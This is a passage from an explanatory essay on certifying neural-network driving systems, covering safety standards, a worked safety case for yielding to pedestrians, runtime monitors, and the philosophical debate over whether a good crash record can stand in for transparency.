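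| British Act, not fully in effect | at least as safe as careful and competent drivers | clear requests to take over, no misleading marketing | duty to disclose, incident inspectors |
| US federal law | recall of defective vehicles, no standard for driving software | no specific duty | crash reports |
| California | certified compliance with traffic law, permit open to suspension | plan for police and firefighters | 30 seconds of data before a collision |
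| China's GB 44721, from July 2027 for new models | minimum requirements for levels 3 and 4 | user training and information | standard test scenarios |

The perspicuity requirements are the weakest. They mostly help people use the car or reconstruct an event, and a manufacturer could meet them without being able to explain the network's decisions.

### Four technical standards

Laws leave most of the engineering detail to technical standards. A manufacturer can cite these standards in its safety case, although they are not binding in themselves.

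ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how well someone could control it. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, which determines how strict the development must be. For brakes, typically level D, the standard allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours from random hardware faults. A driverless car tends to get higher levels than one with driver assistance, because nobody in it can take control.

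ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault. For example, a camera can work as intended and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard divides situations into known and unknown, and into safe and hazardous. Engineers make the known hazardous situations safer and search for the unknown hazardous ones. Regulation 2022/1426 also separates malfunctions from hazards that arise without a fault, using "functional safety" for the former and "operational safety" for the latter, such as a missed detection in fog.

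Neither standard provides much guidance on training data. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, fills this gap for AI in road vehicles. It covers how to derive safety requirements for a learned component, how to specify and check its data, and how to argue that the evidence is sufficient. PAS stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous product. Koopman, who led the drafting, and his colleagues listed the topics that the safety case must address, so that a manufacturer cannot leave out an awkward one. The standard also requires independent assessment and measurements in service that show whether the claims still hold, but it sets no maximum crash rate.

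### Why code review does not fit a trained network

ISO 26262 recommends that engineers inspect the code, trace it to requirements and measure how much of it their tests run. In ordinary software, engineers can use this measurement to find what they still need to test, such as a branch for wet roads that no test has run.

The code that runs a neural network is mostly a loop that multiplies, adds and applies max(0, z). Processing a single photograph of an empty car park runs every line and almost certainly covers both outcomes of max(0, z), because some neurons will be positive and others zero. Test coverage is then 100 per cent, but it would be the same if the weights were random, so it is no evidence that the network works correctly. Engineers could instead count every combination of zero and positive neurons as a separate path, but there are too many combinations to test, which is the same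 problem that verification tools face.

Inspection has the same problem. A reviewer can confirm that the loop is correct, but can't check whether a weight should be 0.031 or 0.032, because no requirement specifies its value. Reviewers therefore also have to examine the data and the training, and test the result.

Regulators are still working out how to regulate neural driving systems. The agenda for a UN working group meeting on 7 to 11 December 2026, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes end-to-end systems and the assessment of the careful driver. A separate UN group on AI in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027.

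### A safety case for one claim

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car yields to pedestrians at crossings. To make this checkable, it specifies that the car fails to yield in at most one of 100,000 encounters, at up to 50 kilometres per hour and without snow. With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 31 metres to stop from that speed. The argument could have four sub-claims:

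| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The definitions of "yield" and "about to cross" match the law and careful driving | legal review, recordings of human drivers | unusual cases, such as a pedestrian who waves the car on |
| The car detects the pedestrian at least 31 metres away | 30,000 recorded encounters without a miss | rare conditions |
| If detection is correct, the car decides to stop in time | proof about a small planning network, or a verified checker | braking distance on a slippery road |
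| The computer and brakes carry out the decision | analysis and tests under ISO 26262 | faults that nobody considered |

The probability that the car fails to yield is at most the sum of the probabilities that the individual steps fail. The evidence is weakest for detection. By the formula 3.0/p, 30,000 encounters without a miss only rule out a miss rate above one in 10,000, which is ten times the failure rate in the claim. Even with perfect planning and brakes, the manufacturer would need 300,000 encounters without a miss to support the claim.

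The total also hides differences between conditions. If only 300 of the 30,000 encounters were on rainy nights, the evidence for those nights is compatible with one miss in 100. The manufacturer can collect more data, add a second sensor that fails for different reasons, or exclude rainy nights from the operational design domain. More data would not help with the first sub-claim, because a car can follow a wrong definition in every test.

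### An early toolbox

*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents a toolbox for building this kind of argument about a network. It draws the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects goals to the strategies, assumptions and evidence behind them. The top goal is that the network functions correctly, assuming the hardware and software have no faults. ISO 26262 deals with such faults, so the argument covers roughly what that standard leaves out. The argument is divided into data preparation, training, testing and operation, and the toolbox supplies evidence for each.

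For data preparation, the toolbox measures how varied the images are. In the example, images can differ by weather (three kinds), day or night, lane (two), road shape (three), and dry or wet surface, which makes 72 combinations. Six photographs of a motorway near Munich cover six of these, or 8.3 per cent. With 40 such categories there would be at least 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, which is too many to cover. The toolbox therefore counts pairs of conditions, such as "rainy and night", and the six photographs cover 32 of the 57 pairs. It also suggests what to photograph next. In this case it suggests a dry right-hand bend on a cloudy night from the inner lane, which would add seven pairs.

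Covering every pair of conditions is achievable, but it is a weak requirement. Nine well-chosen photographs would cover all 57 pairs, but nine are too few to justify trusting a network. A dataset that covers every pair can also lack a dangerous combination of three conditions, such as a wet bend at night. Pair coverage is therefore better for finding gaps in the data than for showing that the data are sufficient.

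The toolbox tests networks by disturbing images and measuring the effect. Random noise reduced one network's confidence in a traffic sign from 100 to 16.6 per cent, whereas haze and fog had almost no effect on its results. The toolbox can also prove simple properties. For example, one network selects which of up to ten detected vehicles the cruise control should follow, and the toolbox checks whether that network could ever select an empty slot in the list.

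While the network is operating, a monitor compares its pattern of active neurons with the patterns recorded during training. If the pattern is new, the monitor warns that the training data do not support the decision. This addresses networks' overconfidence in unfamiliar situations, though a familiar pattern does not guarantee a correct decision. Cheng and colleagues report that Audi used a proprietary version of the monitor on a level 3 component for motorway manoeuvres, but they give no figures on whether it made the component safer.

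### Arguments that favour the maker's conclusion

The manufacturer, which wants to sell the car, writes the safety case and selects the evidence for it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find support for that conclusion and overlook evidence against it. She wanted them to look for ways the system is unsafe instead.

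The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades, and had missed serious dangers.

Defenders of safety cases reply that someone else has to examine the argument. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, and under the UN Regulation an approval authority can reject the case or order more tests. A written argument at least gives them something specific to challenge, such as the 300 rainy-night encounters. But assessors work largely with the manufacturer's data and must know enough about neural networks to notice what is missing. In countries without approval before sale, the authority may see the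 argument only after something has gone wrong.

The second reply is monitoring in service. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology. Monitoring can expose a false claim quickly. If 3,000 cars each meet pedestrians at 50 crossings a day, the fleet has 150,000 encounters daily, and a claimed failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean one or two failures a day. Thirty failures in a day would refute the claim, but the pedestrians would already have been at risk.

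The count must also include failures that the car does not detect. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, for example, it records an empty crossing and no incident. To find such cases, the manufacturer needs a source that does not depend on the car's perception, such as complaints, police reports or human review of randomly sampled video. In Austin, the school district kept its own count of incidents.

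## Is a good safety record enough?

The rules described so far require manufacturers to provide evidence mainly of how a car behaves, and very little about why its network chose an action. Some philosophers think this is right, because nobody asks a human driver for more. Others think a network needs closer scrutiny than a person does, even if it crashes less often.

### The case for relying on the record

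Driving examiners judge candidates by how they drive, not by how their brains recognise pedestrians. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that demanding more transparency from machines than from people is a double standard. They wrote about decisions such as bail and loans, but the argument applies to cars too.

Zerilli and colleagues cite evidence that people know less about their own decisions than they believe. Hunches and dislikes influence a decision, and people then make up a reason that sounds sensible. Listeners are also easily satisfied. In one experiment, people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if the stranger gave a reason, even if it was only "because I have to make copies". Human explanations are still useful. People accept "I braked because the cyclist swerved" even though it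 leaves out everything that happened in the driver's brain. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of algorithms' decisions should be of this everyday kind and need not go further.

They criticise a House of Lords committee that in 2018 called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. If regulators applied that rule literally to cars, they would have to ban a fleet that cannot fully explain its decisions, even if it injures far fewer people than human drivers do.

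For high-stakes decisions, Zerilli and colleagues want certification and regular independent reviews of performance, whether a person or a machine decides. They also accept that the law may demand more accuracy from machines if machines can be much more accurate than people. By this reasoning, a regulator could fairly require robotaxis to crash less often than human drivers, but not to be more transparent than human drivers.

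Medicine provides a second argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have sometimes led to harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Defenders of the record argue that when causes are this poorly understood, careful testing is a better guide than an explanation. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* discusses a position of this kind, reliabilism, as one of three responses to opaque medical models.

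The comparison with medicine only partly justifies relying on a safety record. A drug remains the same molecule after its trial, whereas a robotaxi company keeps changing its software. The comparison also fits some parts of driving better than others. Nobody has a theory of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so testing may be the only way to assess perception. But engineers understand braking distances about as well as they understand bridges, so they can reasonably expect an explicit rule or a proof for that part of the decision.

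Another argument is that people who ask for an explanation usually want something else. Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), found that people want interpretable models for diverse and sometimes conflicting reasons. A nervous passenger may want reassurance, while an engineer wants to know whether the car braked for a shadow. If the aim is safety, crash counts measure it more directly than explanations do. If the aim is compensation, an insurer can pay the victim without anyone understanding the network. But this argument does not cover every case, since an engineer who has to repair a fault needs to know its cause.

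### The cost of waiting

Any demand that delays a safer car leads to deaths that the car would have prevented. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares early and late introduction in the United States. In one scenario, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They improve to about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of all miles driven after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars. People then adopt them faster, within 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

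Kalra and Groves found that introducing autonomous cars early saved more lives in the long term in all 500 possible futures they examined, and in the near term in most. The results depend on the assumption that the cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, and on regulators knowing that a car is 10 per cent safer than human drivers, which is very hard to establish. By the method Kalra used with Paddock, a fleet with a death rate 10 per cent below the human one would have to drive about 22 billion miles for an even chance of showing the difference at 95 per cent confidence. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a chosen level of safety. It also discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and says that he had no influence on the report.

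Kalra adds that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and so cause the most deaths of all. She therefore favours a threshold between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The risk of backlash also gives people who care only about the number of deaths a reason to value openness. Cruise lost its driverless permits partly because it concealed that its car had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

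The argument from delay is strongest against demands that nobody can yet meet, such as fully explaining every decision a large network makes. It has little force against requirements that a company can meet while its cars are running, such as publishing mileage or keeping a readable log.

### The case for a double standard

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are as opaque as networks, but objects that human opacity is "stable, uniform across humans, and safe", while networks differ from each other, change quickly and can go wrong in ways no person would. He is thinking of new forms of discrimination and the fear that an AI system could destroy humanity, but his point also explains why a short driving test works for people. An examiner who sees a candidate stop for one pedestrian can assume that she would also stop for one in a carnival costume,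 and would not drive into a wall with a road painted on it. The best learned drivers in Fail2Drive failed on such walls.

The objection is weaker for a fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of miles. Its crash record reflects strange mistakes as well as ordinary ones, unless the strange ones are too rare to have happened yet.

Other defenders of a double standard argue that machines should be more transparent than people because greater transparency is possible for them. In their view, people should make any important decision as transparent as they reasonably can, and engineers can examine and redesign software far more easily than anyone can examine or redesign a brain. Engineers are also more responsible for what the software does because they control its design, and drivers have a right to privacy that machines lack. The crash of a Boeing 737 MAX off Indonesia in 2018, which killed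 all 189 people on board, shows why engineers need to examine a system's design. The plane's stability software had relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. An everyday explanation would be that the software pushed the nose down because it "believed" the nose was too high, but engineers had to know about the dependence on one sensor to prevent another crash.

This argument shows that we should prefer transparency by default, but not how much safety is worth giving up for it. Transparency also does not help if nobody uses it. The Boeing aircraft crashed even though the software was conventional code that specialists could read.

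The Saarbrücken and Dresden researchers offer broader reasons. *Towards Perspicuity Requirements* names legal, societal and moral ones, which related work develops. On the legal side, Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* that a system cannot count as trustworthy unless it can be shown to comply with the law. The moral reason is that explanations can help people decide responsibly, work out who is to blame and detect discrimination. Holger Hermanns, one of the Saarbrücken researchers, gives a societal reason in Barbara Steffen's interview *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns*. He thinks people should have a right to inspect the software in the cars they own, which they are not allowed to do now.

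### One program in every car

Two fleets can have the same average crash rate but different risks. If 100 human drivers reach a closed motorway ramp in one day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of entering it by mistake, on average one will do so, and it is practically impossible that all 100 will. If identical software controls all 100 cars instead, and has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that sends them all up the ramp, the average is still one car, but the outcome is either none or 100. A long safety record may contain no sign of such a fault before it affects the whole fleet.

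Cars in a real fleet can behave differently even when they run the same software. About 3,000 Waymo cars had the school bus fault, yet most of their encounters with buses apparently passed without incident, because the cars' positions and sensor readings differed. Shared software therefore makes failures more likely to occur together, without making them identical. This is a reason to introduce each new version in a few cars first.

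### What is owed to a victim

Langer and colleagues support a moral right to explanations that let people contest decisions about them. The clearest cases are rejected applications for loans, jobs or visas, where the applicant can try to have the decision changed. A pedestrian hit by an autonomous car can't have the car's decision changed, but she can contest the company's account of the crash, demand compensation and ask whether the same thing will happen to someone else.

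In *Let's Talk AI with Kevin Baum*, the philosopher and computer scientist Kevin Baum distinguishes explaining how a decision came about from justifying it, which means showing whether it was right. A crash victim may need both. "The car detected you 0.8 seconds before impact" explains why the car braked late, but whether it should have been travelling more slowly is a question of justification, which no account of the network's neurons would answer.

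Zerilli and colleagues' everyday standard would give a victim more than it seems to. A human driver who says "I didn't see her" may be lying or mistaken, but a car can record what it detected and when, as Uber's did in Tempe. Such a log is often better evidence than a driver's memory. The car must produce intermediate results for the log, which a purely end-to-end network may not do, but nobody needs to understand individual neurons. Explanations that a model generates in words are a poor substitute as long as they often fail to match its driving.

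### Does an understandable driver perform worse?

Much of the dispute would disappear if interpretable models drove as well as opaque ones. Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), recommends using models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model, and that any other explanation must be wrong about the model in some cases. She also denies that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of previous convictions.

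A planner that receives the speeds and positions of nearby vehicles works with data of this kind, but a network that receives camera pixels does not. The evidence on planners is mixed. Hand-written rules did moderately worse than the best networks on Racetrack, but they did better than the learned drivers in Fail2Drive after researchers extended the rules to handle the unfamiliar scenes. Both sets of rules had exact information, so neither result shows how such rules would perform in a real car with imperfect sensors.

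Zerilli and colleagues believe that deep networks tend to outperform more inspectable methods. Langer and colleagues say developers can make some systems explainable without reducing accuracy or efficiency, but not others. For cars, this suggests combining opaque perception with a planner or checker that people can read, although this design loses information between the two parts.

### Has understanding prevented failures?

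A well-known example of prevention comes from medicine. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predict which patients will die of pneumonia. The most accurate was a neural network, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home could have put them in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that people could read and correct. Critics reply that the network was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs that care. But a hospital could not have discovered the problem from the network's accuracy alone.

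In the public cases from driving, understanding the system has mainly helped engineers repair it after a failure. Uber reversed four design decisions after the Tempe crash, and Waymo traced the school bus incidents to a change in prediction. These cases probably understate the benefit of understanding, because faults that engineers find before release do not lead to crash reports.

The diesel emissions scandal, which Hermanns often returns to, shows how a good record can mislead and how a better one can correct it. Car makers had written software, with no neural network involved, that kept exhaust emissions low during official tests and let them rise on the road. Outsiders noticed the fraud by measuring emissions from cars in ordinary traffic, not by inspecting code. Hermanns points out that it was still extremely difficult to work out exactly what the software did, and that the German authority's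 experts knew how to measure exhaust but not much about analysing software. A robotaxi's crash record comes from public roads, so software that behaves well only in official tests would not improve it, but the record still relies on mileage figures that the company supplies.

### Does the record carry over to the next version?

A person's driving changes slowly, so ten years without a crash are good evidence about the eleventh. A software update can change overnight how every car in a fleet drives. The number of earlier updates that went well is therefore better evidence about a new update than the number of miles driven, but it is much smaller. If a company has put out 20 releases and none had a dangerous fault, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of such a fault in a release is at most about 14 per cent. That calculation treats all releases as alike. The company can do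 better if it tests each release thoroughly, but then it relies on the tests as well as on the record.

Monitoring makes up for much of this uncertainty for injury crashes, because a release soon drives far enough to show a large rise. Deaths are too rare for that. If a release raises the death rate fivefold, from 0.5 to 2.5 per 100 million miles, and drives 30 million miles before it is replaced, there is a 47 per cent chance that nobody dies in that time and the count does not show the increase.

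### How safe people want the cars to be

Automated vehicles have to prove themselves "in the context of the public's expectations", according to *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* in Issues in Science and Technology. These expectations are high. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, some for self-driving cars and others for cars with human drivers. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be tolerated equally. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk.

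By Waymo's own benchmark, its cars have 5.6 times fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, which would meet the fourfold to fivefold standard. In the insurers' comparison of crashes that a reasonable person would report, the factor is only 3.2, and both factors are far below a hundred. The comparison with these standards is rough because the respondents did not judge these particular crash rates.

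Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 participants and found two reasons for such demands. People distrust algorithms, and most believe that they drive better than average. Someone who thinks she crashes half as often as the average driver would regard a car that is 40 per cent safer than average as less safe than her own driving. She may be wrong, but some drivers are right, and they would take on more risk by switching to a car that is only slightly safer than average.

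Other experiments suggest that people also demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, so the double standard exists among the public as well as in policy. These findings describe people's preferences but don't establish that they are reasonable. Regulators might still have to take these preferences into account, because autonomous cars can't save lives if people refuse to use them.

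### A positive balance of risks

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the transport ministry, proposed a less demanding test in 2017. Under this test, authorities may license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, in other words "a positive balance of risks". If the balance is clearly positive, technically unavoidable risks do not rule out licensing. The EU later set a similar requirement, that overall risk be no higher than with manual driving.

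Automation can reduce total deaths while increasing the risk to some people. Suppose that human drivers in a region cause 100 deaths a year, 70 among people in cars and 30 among pedestrians. After automation, 20 people in cars and 40 pedestrians die each year. Total deaths fall by 40, but ten more pedestrians die, and they may never have chosen to ride in such a car. The commission also said that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people. However, it wrote this about unavoidable accidents, where a car might be programmed to choose between victims, and it is not clear that the rule covers a gradual shift in who is killed.

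Hermanns considers learned systems extremely good at optimising for the average case, but wants strict rules wherever that is not enough. Crash counts can't show whether an autonomous car is safe for small groups such as wheelchair users, because so few crashes involve them. Detecting harm to them requires targeted tests, for example with many images of people in wheelchairs, which can be run even if nobody can explain the network.

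### When the demands conflict

Suppose a company can choose between two planners. One is simple enough to read and verify, and has 0.9 injury crashes per million miles. The other is a large network that has 0.6, but in some releases an unnoticed fault raises this to 3. If every release stays in use for the same distance, the network is better on average if fewer than one release in eight is faulty. Twenty good releases are not quite enough to show this, because they rule out only a fault rate above 14 per cent.

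The result changes if the company notices a bad release after a tenth of the planned distance and goes back to the previous version. The network then averages at most 0.84 crashes per million miles, even if every release starts out faulty, and remains the better choice. For injuries, close monitoring can therefore outweigh the advantage of a readable planner, but it may not for deaths, because a fleet can drive the whole distance without the fault showing up.

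A demand for proof can also make the car worse. Networks trained to withstand larger disturbances classified far fewer photographs correctly, and a checker designed for the worst case from every other driver makes the car leave gaps that reduce the road's capacity. When accuracy and explainability conflict, Langer and colleagues ask developers to justify their choice and auditors to examine it, but do not say which should take priority. This would at least prevent a company from describing a commercial preference as a technical necessity.

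Passengers have good reason to put dependability first. They are in the car for a few minutes, cannot correct it and gain little from a description of its neural network. They do need to know what the car is about to do and how to stop it. They can leave verification to independent parties.

Verifiability matters most to a regulator, because the regulator has no other way to know whether a car is dependable. It also has to judge each new release before there are crash data for it. A regulator that saw only the average crash rate would have missed the school bus fault. It might therefore accept a slightly worse planner if that planner came with a proof of how it behaves in rare, deadly situations, but it would be unlikely to accept one that injures 50% more people.

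The victim of a crash would have preferred a more dependable car, however it worked inside. After the crash, the car's excellent average safety does not help her. She needs an understandable record of what the car detected and did, and a way to check that the company has not changed it or left anything out.
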